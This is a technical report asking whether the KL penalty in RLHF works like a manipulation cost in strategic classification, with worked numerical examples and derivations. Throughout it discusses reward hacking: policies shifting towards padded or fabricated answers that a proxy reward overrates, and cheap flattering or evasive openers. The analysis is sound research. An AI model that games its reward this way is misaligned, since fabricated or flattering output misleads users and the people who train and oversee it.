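# Is the KL penalty in reward-model optimization a manipulation cost?

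## What are the two settings, and what would make KL a manipulation cost?

When developers train a language model on human preferences, they subtract a KL penalty from its reward. The penalty grows as the model's behaviour departs from that of a fixed starting model. Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory about people who alter their own data to get a better decision from a classifier, and manipulation cost is the loss a person incurs by altering the data. Both terms are subtracted from a score and limit how far it is worth raising that score. Whether they are alike in other ways depends on how the two settings work.

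### Training a language model on human preferences

Given a text prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible text responses and draws one response from it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that adjusts behaviour to raise a numerical reward, this distribution is called a policy and written π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the response.

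Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant method for bringing that distribution closer to what people want. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes it in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a model on a fixed set of expert demonstrations to get the reference policy, π_ref. Next, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices so that it gives any response a numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average score of its responses.

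The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards split the annotators evenly, and a lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of comparisons.

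In the last phase the algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses y drawn from π. The r in this formula is a proxy reward, because it stands in for the judgment that people would actually give. That judgment, or whatever standard the proxy should track, is the gold reward. Asking people about every response is expensive, so researchers often let a fixed gold reward model take the annotators' place, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The gap between proxy and gold scores, the proxy–gold gap, then becomes something they can measure.

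KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), summed over responses y.

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a short answer and a padded answer with the same content, and the reference policy gives the short one 80 per cent of the time. If training moves the policy to an even split, the divergence is 0.5·log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats. It rises to about 0.83 nats if the policy gives the padded answer 80 per cent of the time, and to log 5, or about 1.61 nats, if it always does.

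If the reward model scores the padded answer one point higher, the even split raises the average proxy reward by 0.3. At λ = 1 its KL penalty is 0.22, so it does better than leaving the policy unchanged. Padding 80 per cent of the time gains 0.6 but has a penalty of 0.83, so it does worse. At λ = 0.05, the coefficient in most of the runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), even the policy that always pads gains 0.8 with a penalty of only 0.08. The effect of a coefficient depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so this comparison only illustrates how λ weights divergence against reward.

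In practice, training runs estimate the KL penalty instead of summing over all possible responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the common method, which is to sample responses from the model being trained and average the difference between their log-probabilities under that model and under the reference. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint. Runs like those in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* spread the penalty over the tokens, the word fragments that make up a response, but apply the reward model's score only at the last token. The penalty on a single response can be negative, because the model being trained may give that response a lower probability than the reference does. In the example, at the even split and λ = 1, the penalty is 0.92 for each padded answer and −0.47 for each short one. Only the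 average over the trained model's own responses is sure to be zero or more.

Developers have given several reasons for the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) lists three: the penalty keeps the output varied, keeps the policy from straying too far from the range where the reward model is valid, and keeps the text coherent and on topic in tasks where annotators judged only style. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also uses it to keep outputs from differing too much from those the reward model saw in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, adds the penalty at each token to reduce overoptimization, where a higher proxy reward brings a lower gold reward.

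These reasons stem from a general weakness of learned evaluators. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in training, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data. On those outputs, the score depends mostly on superficial traits that used to accompany quality, such as length or a confident tone.

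So the usual justification for the penalty concerns trust in a measurement and involves no cost to anyone. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) goes further in that direction by treating the reference policy as a prior and the reward as evidence, so that training approximates an updated belief about which texts are good. The objective is the same under the Bayesian and cost interpretations, so the Bayesian one doesn't rule out a manipulation cost, but it does show that the formula alone doesn't determine whether the penalty is one.

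### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Studies have found that the number of books in the parents' household correlates strongly with a student's success at school, so a school might want to use that number to select students. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread ones. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

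Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Each individual has features x, and a true classifier h assigns those features the label +1 or −1. Jury publishes a classifier f, which also takes the values +1 (accept) and −1 (reject). Contestant sees f and may change x to x′, at a manipulation cost c(x, x′) that both players know. Contestant's payoff is

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

and the choice of x′ that maximizes it is the best response. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(x′) equals h(x), the true label of the features as they were before the change. Economists call a game of this form, in which one player commits and the other then responds, a Stackelberg game.

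Acceptance raises Contestant's payoff before costs from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. If Jury would accept him without a move, he doesn't move. Otherwise, he finds the lowest-cost x′ that f accepts and moves there only if the cost is below 2. At a cost of exactly 2, the model assumes that he stays.

Suppose a school admits applicants who score 70 or more on a test, and each extra point costs an applicant 0.2, say for coaching in test tricks that teaches nothing else. An applicant at 62 needs eight points, which cost 1.6 and leave a payoff of −0.6. That is better than the −1 for being rejected, so this applicant gets the coaching. An applicant at 55 would need fifteen points at a cost of 3, and is better off being rejected. Everyone who starts above 60 gets in, and those who start between 60 and 70 end up with a score of exactly 70. If 70 is the true standard, Jury wrongly admits everyone in that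 second group.

Jury can undo this by publishing a mark of 80. Reaching that mark is then worthwhile only for applicants whose original score is above 70, so the right people get in. Someone at exactly 70 is indifferent and stays out. But this burdens deserving applicants, because someone who originally scored 72 must add eight useless points to win a place they would have won with a 72 on an honest test.

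The number 2 comes only from the choice of labels. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), the labels are 0 and 1, and candidates move only if the cost is below 1. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), acceptance is worth some positive amount γ, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) includes a trade-off parameter λ in its model of the agent's choice. So the weight of the cost relative to the gain from acceptance is a free parameter in strategic classification, as it is in RLHF.

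The raised pass mark is an instance of a general result about separable costs, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which gives the cost of being in a state regardless of how one got there. A household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the 50 extra books, and going down is free. Hardt and colleagues prove that under such a cost, Jury can do no better than to accept whenever c₂(x′) is at least some threshold s. Contestant is then accepted exactly when c₁(x) > s − 2, so Jury can find the best cutoff for c₁(x) and publish a threshold 2 units higher. Their algorithm tries the candidate thresholds on labelled examples, keeps the one with the fewest errors, and comes close to the best achievable accuracy.

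Other cost functions make Jury's task harder. Hardt and colleagues show that when c can be any metric (a symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality), even getting close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. How well Jury can correct for gaming therefore depends on the form of the cost function as well as the size of the cost.

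They also tested the separable case on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The cost roughly modeled the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message, for instance by removing the malware link it was written to spread. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the cost model was substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming.

### Matching the parts

The two settings line up as follows.

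| Part | Strategic classification | Feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Moves first | Jury, who publishes f | Trainer, who fixes the reward model |
| Responds | Contestant | Policy, as the training algorithm adjusts it |
| Starting point | Original features x | A response drawn from the reference policy |
| End point | Changed features x′ | A response drawn from the trained policy |
| Gain | f(x′), either +1 or −1 | Proxy reward, any real number |
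| Deduction | c(x, x′) | λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| Standard of truth | h(x), the label of the original features | Gold reward of the new response |

Three of the rows match only loosely. A reward model gives graded scores, so feedback training has no fixed prize of 2 and no cost above which all movement stops. The starting point is a fact about a person in Jury's setting but a hypothetical draw in RLHF, which doesn't record which old response a new one replaced. The standard of truth differs more seriously, because Jury wants to recover what was true before anyone moved, while the trainer wants the movement itself to produce better responses.

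### Leaders and followers in feedback training

Several papers treat feedback training as a Stackelberg game, but they differ on who leads. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) puts the reward predictor at the upper level of a two-level optimization problem and the policy at the lower level, which is Jury's order. (The penalty in that title is a method for solving two-level problems and is unrelated to KL.) People compare samples from the policy, so the choice of reward has to account for the policy's reaction, much as Jury does when she raises the mark.

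Gauthier and colleagues reverse the order. They study iterative RLHF, in which developers keep retraining the reward model on responses from the current policy. The policy optimizer leads by committing to a distribution of responses, and the reward model follows by fitting the feedback on them. The gradient of the leader's objective is the sum of the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, and a steering term for how the policy's outputs affect the next reward model. Standard training drops the steering term. The policy then settles on poor responses that score well, and the feedback on those responses reinforces the reward model's errors. Gauthier and colleagues propose restoring the missing term as an extra penalty, which they tested on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The leader's objective includes the KL term throughout, but only to keep updates close to the reference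 policy.

In a third arrangement, both players are policies. In the game of Pásztor and colleagues, the leader gives a response, and the follower sees it and tries to give one that people would prefer. Each player's objective contains a KL term with its own coefficient and reference policy. Formally, this term is very close to a cost for the player, but Pásztor and colleagues use it as a regularizer. The game has a unique solution when the coefficients are positive and may have several when they are zero.

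Most accounts of RLHF describe a single round, in which developers freeze the reward model before they optimize the policy against it. The developers move first, as Jury does, but they don't anticipate the response as Jury would, because they train the reward model on responses that the policy gave before it had any reward model to exploit. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) uses "naive" for the corresponding strategy of training a classifier on unmodified data and then applying it to people who have modified theirs, as the school does when it publishes 70 without adjusting it for gaming.

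Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give an economic account of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward. They model the designer as a principal, the AI system as an agent and the reward model as an incomplete measure of performance. The agent divides limited effort among many dimensions of quality, and they prove that it puts too little into those the evaluation misses. The limit on effort restrains the agent in their model. Their argument has no KL term and does not use strategic classification.

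No published paper appears to take the remaining step of identifying the KL term with c(x, x′). The matching in the table and the tests that follow from it are therefore this report's own.

### Four tests for the analogy

Similar algebra is a weak reason to call the KL penalty a manipulation cost. To count as one, it should produce the same response, use the same notion of distance, fall on the same kind of party and be equally able to limit gaming.

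In Contestant's best response, each individual either stays where it is or moves to the lowest-cost point that Jury accepts. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective is instead exponential tilting, which reweights the whole reference distribution by a factor of exp(reward/λ). The two responses agree only if some population of Contestants, with some cost c, would produce the tilted distribution through their separate decisions.

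*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* requires a valid cost function to be continuous, to be zero for someone who stays put, and to rise as x′ moves away from x along a straight line. *Beyond Rational Illusion* notes that researchers usually choose the Mahalanobis distance, which weights directions in feature space differently. KL is also zero when nothing changes, but it doesn't depend on how far apart two responses are. Suppose the padded answer in the example above were replaced with a string of gibberish that the reference policy also gives 20 per cent of the time. The KL of an even split would still be 0.22 nats. A transport cost, which weights each unit of probability by how far it moves, would differ between the two cases.

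In strategic classification, parents pay for books and spammers lose revenue, and Jury does not choose these costs. In RLHF, the trainer chooses λ. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports trying four values between 0.01 and 0.05, and lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models because those runs did better with a lighter penalty. The analogy may still hold, since Levanon and Rosenfeld let the system change the cost function. In their example, a bank uses the number of an applicant's credit cards in its loan decisions and also issues credit cards, so its own fees affect the cost of manipulation. But the bank starts from a cost that existed before it intervened, and it is penalized for departing from that cost. A trainer who sets λ to zero removes the whole KL charge, and the objective contains no earlier cost that would remain.

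The last test is whether raising the cost reduces gaming by a predictable amount. At 0.2 per point nobody moves ten points or more, and at 0.4 nobody moves five or more, so Jury can work out how much gaming to expect and set the mark accordingly. A KL penalty that worked the same way would shrink the proxy–gold gap as λ rises, by an amount the trainer could predict. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives some reason to doubt that it does. In its reinforcement learning runs, the penalty raised the policy's proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

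## How does a policy respond when deviation is charged in KL?

The KL penalty has an exact best response, as a manipulation cost does, so we can compare the two before considering how well training works in practice.

### The exact optimum

The objective is an average over prompts, and if nothing restricts the policy, each prompt is a separate problem. For a single prompt, leaving out x, the reward and the penalty fit into one sum:

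E[r] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals λ·log exp(r(y)/λ), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

E[r] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −λ · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)] ).

The product in square brackets is never negative, but its sum over all responses usually isn't 1. Call that sum Z. Dividing the product by Z gives a probability distribution,

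π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

and replacing the product with Z·π*(y) gives

E[r] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum and its value is λ·log Z. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* contains a version of this proof, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it for an agent's whole sequence of states. Any other policy falls short of the optimal value by λ times its KL divergence from π*, measured in nats.

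Exponential tilting changes the odds between any two responses in a simple way:

log(π*(y)/π*(y′)) = log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′))/λ.

If one response earns λ points more reward than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.72, whatever other responses exist. But a response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

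Suppose the reference policy answers some prompt with a plain answer 90 per cent of the time, a padded answer 9 per cent and a fabricated answer 1 per cent. The reward model scores these 0, 1 and 3 respectively, badly overrating the fabrication. The optimal policy at four values of λ is as follows.

| λ | Plain | Padded | Fabricated | Average reward | KL (nats) | λ·log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
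| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.823 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.720 | 2.28 | 2.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 2.99 | 4.57 | 1.85 |

At λ = 0.25 the policy gives the fabricated answer 99.6 per cent of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is close to 4.61 nats, the value it would have if it always gave that answer. As λ falls, the padded answer first becomes more likely and then less likely. A response is more likely than it was under the reference policy exactly when its reward is above λ·log Z. This threshold rises from 0.12, the reference policy's average reward, towards 3, the highest reward, as λ falls. The padded answer's reward of 1 is above the threshold at λ = 0.5 and below it at λ = 0.25.

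This threshold separates responses that gain probability from those that lose it, whereas Contestant's threshold separates people who move from people who stay. If the 90 per cent of draws that are plain answers were Contestants who all faced the same cost of switching to the fabricated answer, none would switch while the cost was above 3, and all would switch once it fell below 3. Under the KL penalty, the fabricated answer's share rises from 4 per cent to 15, 72 and 99.6 as λ falls, and no response's probability ever reaches zero.

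All-or-nothing behaviour returns only when the penalty is removed (λ = 0), and the optimal policy then gives only the highest-scoring response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty therefore also serves to keep the output varied, which is unrelated to gaming.

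The gradual response also limits the effect of a small change in the reward model. If no score changes by more than Δ, no probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2Δ/λ). At λ = 1, a change of 0.1 in the scores alters any probability by at most 22 per cent, whereas the same change could move a whole group of identical Contestants across their threshold. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, use this property to protect annotators' privacy. Given enough data on the possible responses, a response drawn from the optimal policy reveals little about any one annotator's label.

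### A penalty or a budget

A trainer can set a KL budget K instead of subtracting a penalty, and look for the policy with the highest proxy reward among those whose divergence is at most K. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) pose the problem this way in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

The penalty and budget forms have the same solutions. Suppose π* is the optimum at some λ and has divergence K. Any other policy with a divergence of K or less has a penalty no larger than that of π*. If it also earned more reward, it would score higher than π* on the penalized objective, so π* would not be the optimum. Therefore π* also solves the budget problem with budget K. As λ falls from very large values towards zero, the divergence of π* rises continuously from 0 to its maximum, which is 4.61 nats in the example, so every budget between those limits corresponds to one value of λ.

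That λ is the rate at which the average reward rises with the KL budget, which economists call a shadow price. When 1/λ rises slightly, the average reward rises by the variance of the reward under π* times the change, and the divergence rises by 1/λ times as much. The reward therefore rises by λ per nat of divergence. At a budget of 0.33 nats, where λ = 1, another hundredth of a nat allows about 0.01 more reward. At 4.57 nats, it allows only 0.0025.

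Aouad and colleagues set a single limit on the average KL divergence over all prompts, so the penalty per unit of divergence is the same for every prompt. The optimal policy then tends to diverge more on prompts where the reward model's scores differ widely, and little on prompts where every response scores about the same.

A KL penalty and a KL budget are interchangeable only while the rewards stay fixed. Matějka and McKay (2015) note in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, a study of how people with limited attention choose, that multiplying every payoff by a constant has the same effect as dividing λ by it. If the reward model's scores double while λ stays at 1, the policy in the example moves to the row for λ = 0.5, and its divergence jumps from 0.33 to 2.84 nats. Under a budget of 0.33 nats, doubling the scores leaves the policy unchanged and raises the λ implied by the budget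 from 1 to 2.

A manipulation cost is like the KL penalty in that its effect depends on the stakes. If admission became twice as valuable, applicants would be willing to buy up to twice as much coaching. A KL budget is more like a legal cap on hours of coaching, which stays the same however valuable admission is.

### What the penalty charges for

The KL divergence splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)·[−log π_ref(y)] − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y)·log π(y).

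The surprisal of a response under the reference policy is −log π_ref(y), which is 0.11 for the plain answer, 2.41 for the padded answer and 4.61 for the fabricated one. Surprisal depends only on the response and the reference policy, so λ times the surprisal is a fixed penalty on each response. The KL divergence is the trained policy's average surprisal minus its entropy, H(π), which is high when the policy spreads its probability widely and zero when it always gives the same response. For the same average surprisal, the penalty is therefore larger when the policy concentrates on a few responses. At λ = 1 in the example, the average surprisal is 1.20 and the entropy is 0.86, which gives the KL divergence of 0.33 in the table, up to rounding.

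If surprisal were the whole penalty, the best policy would always give the response with the highest reward minus λ times its surprisal. In the example, that is the plain answer when λ is above 0.667 and the fabricated answer when λ is below it, so the policy would switch completely at that point, as a group of identical Contestants would. The entropy term in the KL penalty makes the shift gradual. At λ = 0.667, the optimal policy under the full KL penalty gives the plain and fabricated answers 41 per cent of the time each and the padded answer 18 per cent.

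The entropy term also makes the penalty on a response depend on how often the policy gives it. The penalty is λ·[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)], which increases with π(y). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* shows that subtracting this penalty from r(y) gives an adjusted reward that changes whenever the policy does. At the optimum, the adjusted reward is λ·log Z for every response. At λ = 1, the fabricated answer has a reward of 3 and a penalty of 2.70. The plain answer has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.30, because the policy now gives it less often than the reference does. Both answers therefore have an adjusted reward of 0.30.

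Drivers similarly spread themselves over several routes until none is quicker than another. Hardt and colleagues' cost function has no such congestion effect, because it assigns the same cost to a move from x to x′ whether one person makes it or a thousand do.

The KL penalty on a response adds up token by token. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio of the two policies is a sum over tokens. Averaging over responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence, which says that the divergence over a whole response is the sum of the divergences between the two next-token distributions, each averaged over the text the trained policy has written so far. The same small deviation per token therefore incurs a larger penalty in a longer answer. A policy that differs from the reference by 0.01 nats at every token accumulates 2 nats over 200 tokens and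 10 nats over 1,000.

The KL sum grows only at tokens where the two policies differ. Suppose the reference policy opens with the word "Certainly" 10 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 90 per cent but leaves the rest of the text as the reference would have continued it. The KL is 1.76 nats at the first token and zero afterwards, however long the answer is. If that first word commits the model to a flattering or evasive answer, the KL for the whole change in content is still only 1.76 nats.

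The optimal policy can also be written token by token. The value of an unfinished text is defined as λ times the log of the average of exp(r/λ) over completions sampled from the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by exp(change in value/λ). It therefore shifts probability wherever the possible next tokens lead to different values, even though the reward model scores only the finished response.

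### A crowd of individual choosers

A population of individuals, each making its own decision, can produce the tilted distribution. Give every agent a private random number G(y) for each response, drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below g is exp(−e^(−g)). Each agent then picks the response that maximizes

r(y)/λ + log π_ref(y) + G(y).

Write v(y) for the first two terms. An agent whose noise for y is g picks y if every other G(y′) is below g + v(y) − v(y′). Multiplying the chances of these events and averaging over g gives

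P(y) = ∫ e^(−g) · exp(−S·e^(−g)) dg = 1/S, where S = Σ exp(v(y′) − v(y)), summed over all y′ including y.

Since 1/S equals exp(v(y)) divided by the sum of exp(v(y′)), the share of agents who pick y is exactly π*(y).

Multiplying the agent's score by λ doesn't change its choice, and it makes the penalties easier to see. Each agent maximizes r(y), minus λ times the surprisal of y, plus λ·G(y). The penalty for a response is fixed and doesn't grow when more agents choose it, because the variety that the entropy term forces on a single policy now comes from differences between agents. At λ = 1, an agent without noise would pick the plain answer, but with the noise, a third of the agents pick something else.

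We can also give these agents a starting point and a cost of moving from it. Without any reward, each agent picks the response with the highest score log π_ref(y) + G(y), and the distribution of their choices matches the reference policy. An agent's cost of switching to another response is λ times how much lower that response scores. This cost is zero for staying and never negative, and the agent switches only if the gain in reward exceeds it, which is Contestant's rule. At λ = 1, about 90 of every 100 agents start at the plain answer, 67 of them stay there, and 23 leave for an answer with a higher reward. Doubling λ doubles every agent's switching cost, just as doubling the price of coaching would double the cost for every applicant.

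Individual decisions can reproduce the policy's response only if agents at the same starting point have different private costs. In Hardt and colleagues' game, one cost function applies to everyone and Jury knows it, whereas here Jury could know only the distribution of costs. The switching costs are also invented for the comparison, since a training run contains no agents.

Economists have used the formula for decades as a form of the multinomial logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed in 1974 to predict choices among a set of options. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), McFadden's agents are fully informed and choose deterministically, and their choices look random only because the economist can't observe all the differences in their tastes. The standard model gives all options equal initial weight. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*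 (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which each option has its own initial bias, and setting that bias to log π_ref(y) gives the tilted policy. In this version, the noise represents mistakes made under time pressure. Someone with no time to think chooses according to the bias, and someone with unlimited time picks the best option.

The Gumbel noise is the weak point of this account. It produces the logit formula, but as Matějka and McKay observe, there is no clear economic or psychological reason why people's errors should follow that distribution. They get the same formula without assuming any noise. Their decision maker doesn't know what each option is worth and can find out at a cost of λ per unit of information, for example by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price per question. The best strategy is to choose option i, when the options' true payoffs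 are v₁, v₂ and so on, with probability

P_i(v) = P⁰_i·exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P⁰_j·exp(v_j/λ),

where P⁰_i is how often the person chooses option i on average over everything the payoffs might be. This is exponential tilting with P⁰ in place of the reference policy. The person's total information cost equals λ times the average KL divergence of P(v) from P⁰. The main difference is that P⁰ results from the person's own beliefs and from λ, while developers fix the reference policy in advance.

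An older explanation treats KL as the cost of acting precisely. In Mattsson and Weibull's (2002) *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, carrying out an intended choice takes effort, the disutility of that effort is subtracted from the payoff, and one particular disutility function yields the logit formula. Costain (2015), in *Control costs & bargaining*, states that the formula follows when relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, measures the precision of the choice.

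In both of these models, KL is a real cost, and the person making the choice bears it. It is the cost of learning or taking care, and that effort makes the person choose better by their own standards. A manipulation cost is the cost of creating a false appearance, and an honest individual who doesn't need to move never incurs it. The KL penalty therefore resembles these economic costs much more in its mathematics than in its purpose.

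The match between the noisy crowd and the costly choice extends beyond the KL cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for given prior beliefs, a person facing an information cost can reproduce any choice model with additive private noise, if the cost takes a suitable form. Gumbel noise corresponds to the KL cost, and other kinds of noise correspond to other costs. So we can't tell from observed choice frequencies whether they came from a crowd with varied tastes or from one person facing an information cost.

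The reference weights matter especially for language, because the same answer usually has many wordings. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that in the logit model, adding a duplicate of an option increases the pair's total share. If π_ref were uniform, the KL penalty would reduce to an entropy bonus, as Zhang and colleagues note, and an answer with a thousand paraphrases would gain an advantage from their number alone. But a language model already divides an answer's probability among its paraphrases. If they all earn the same reward, tilting multiplies each part by the same factor, and the answer's total share is the same as if it had only one wording.

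### The Bayesian interpretation

The same formula is Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference policy as a prior over responses, exp(r(y)/λ) as the likelihood of the evidence, and π* as the posterior. This likelihood has to be a probability, so no reward can be positive. Subtracting a large enough constant from every score meets this condition and changes only Z, not π*. Subtracting 3 in the example gives scores of −3, −2 and 0, which at λ = 1 become likelihoods of 0.05, 0.14 and 1. If these are taken as the probabilities that each answer is acceptable, conditioning the reference policy on the answer being acceptable gives the row for λ = 1.

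On this interpretation, λ sets the strength of the evidence. At λ = 0.25, the evidence favours the fabricated answer over the plain one by about 163,000 to 1, which far outweighs the prior odds of 90 to 1 against it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes strong penalties as producing a modest update, and weak ones as coming close to treating the observation as certain.

A Bayesian can also get the tilted policy without training, by filtering. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that can't examine every option, so it draws candidates from its prior and accepts each with a probability that depends on the candidate's utility. If the probability of accepting y is exp((r(y) − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest reward, the accepted responses follow π* exactly. In the example, this takes about 15 draws per accepted response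 at λ = 1 and about 100 at λ = 0.25. A lower λ requires more searching, which is a kind of cost, but the search only discards candidates and doesn't replace an honest answer with a dishonest one.

The tilt therefore fits a belief update or a filter as well as it fits a group of strategic agents, so its shape is consistent with a manipulation cost but can't be evidence for one.

### The optimum and the trained network

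The results above describe the optimal policy, π*, which a trained network may not reach. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* notes that π* may lie outside the set of distributions that the network's architecture can represent. It distinguishes choosing a target that doesn't express what people want from approximating a good target badly, and only the second is a failure of training.

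Training also stops after a limited number of steps. Most of the reinforcement learning runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the coefficient λ to zero, for which the formula predicts a complete collapse onto the highest-scoring responses. Instead, the policies' divergence from their starting point grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so where they ended up depended on when training stopped. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also implicitly penalizes departures from a recent version of the policy, which slows this growth.

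A trained policy can also change its text in ways that raise the KL without raising the reward. The tilted policy has the highest possible proxy reward at a given divergence, so a network that makes such changes always scores below it. A larger λ discourages these changes, which may be why the penalized runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reached higher proxy rewards at the same divergence.

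## How does a cost on distributions differ from a cost on each agent's movement?

The noisy agents that reproduce exponential tilting have switching costs that come from their private random numbers and don't depend on how different two responses are. In strategic classification, each move has its own cost. To compare these costs with KL, we can add them up over a whole population and see what kind of cost results.

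### From individual moves to a transport cost

Hardt and colleagues define Contestant's payoff as the population average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)), where a person with features x moves to Δ(x). Let μ be the distribution of the original features and ν the distribution after everyone has moved. The average gain, f(Δ(x)), depends only on ν, because it measures the share of people accepted, regardless of who they are. The average cost, c(x, Δ(x)), depends on μ and ν and also on who moved where.

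Many sets of moves can turn μ into ν. Suppose two applicants score 60 and 65 before coaching, and the two scores afterwards are 65 and 70. Either the weaker applicant gained ten points or each applicant gained five. If a ten-point gain costs more than two five-point gains, the same change in the distribution can have two different costs. The transport cost is the lowest average cost of any set of moves that produces the change:

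T_c(μ, ν) = min over P of Σ P(x, x′)·c(x, x′),

where P(x, x′) is the share of the population that moves from x to x′. The shares leaving each x must add up to μ(x), and the shares arriving at each x′ must add up to ν(x′). When c is a distance, T_c is the Wasserstein distance, written W₁.

People who each choose their own best response reach this minimum without coordinating. Suppose a cheaper set of moves led from the same μ to the same ν. The average gain would be the same and the average cost lower, so somebody would be doing better than their best response, which is impossible. Contestant's best responses therefore maximize

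E[f(x′)] − T_c(μ, ν)

over all possible ν, where E is the average over ν. This is the RLHF objective with a transport cost in place of λ·KL. We can therefore find out how a KL penalty differs from a manipulation cost by finding out how KL differs from a transport cost.

### Distance and starting point

Suppose responses lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 10, and the distance between two positions measures how different the responses are. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If training moves 0.10 of the probability from position 0 to position 1, the new probabilities are 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01, and the KL divergence is

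0.88·log(0.88/0.98) + 0.11·log(0.11/0.01) = 0.169 nats.

If the same 0.10 of probability moves to position 10 instead, the probabilities at positions 1 and 10 swap, and the KL is still 0.169 nats. At a rate of 1 per unit of probability per unit of distance, the transport cost is 0.1 for the move to position 1 and 1.0 for the move to position 10.

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na et al., 2026) illustrates the same point with a model that names the animal in a picture of a small cat. The reference policy favours "cat", one trained policy favours "kitten" and another favours "table". KL is infinite for both trained policies because each gives responses that the reference never gives. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, is finite but the same for both. Only the Wasserstein distance is smaller for the "kitten" policy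 than for the "table" policy.

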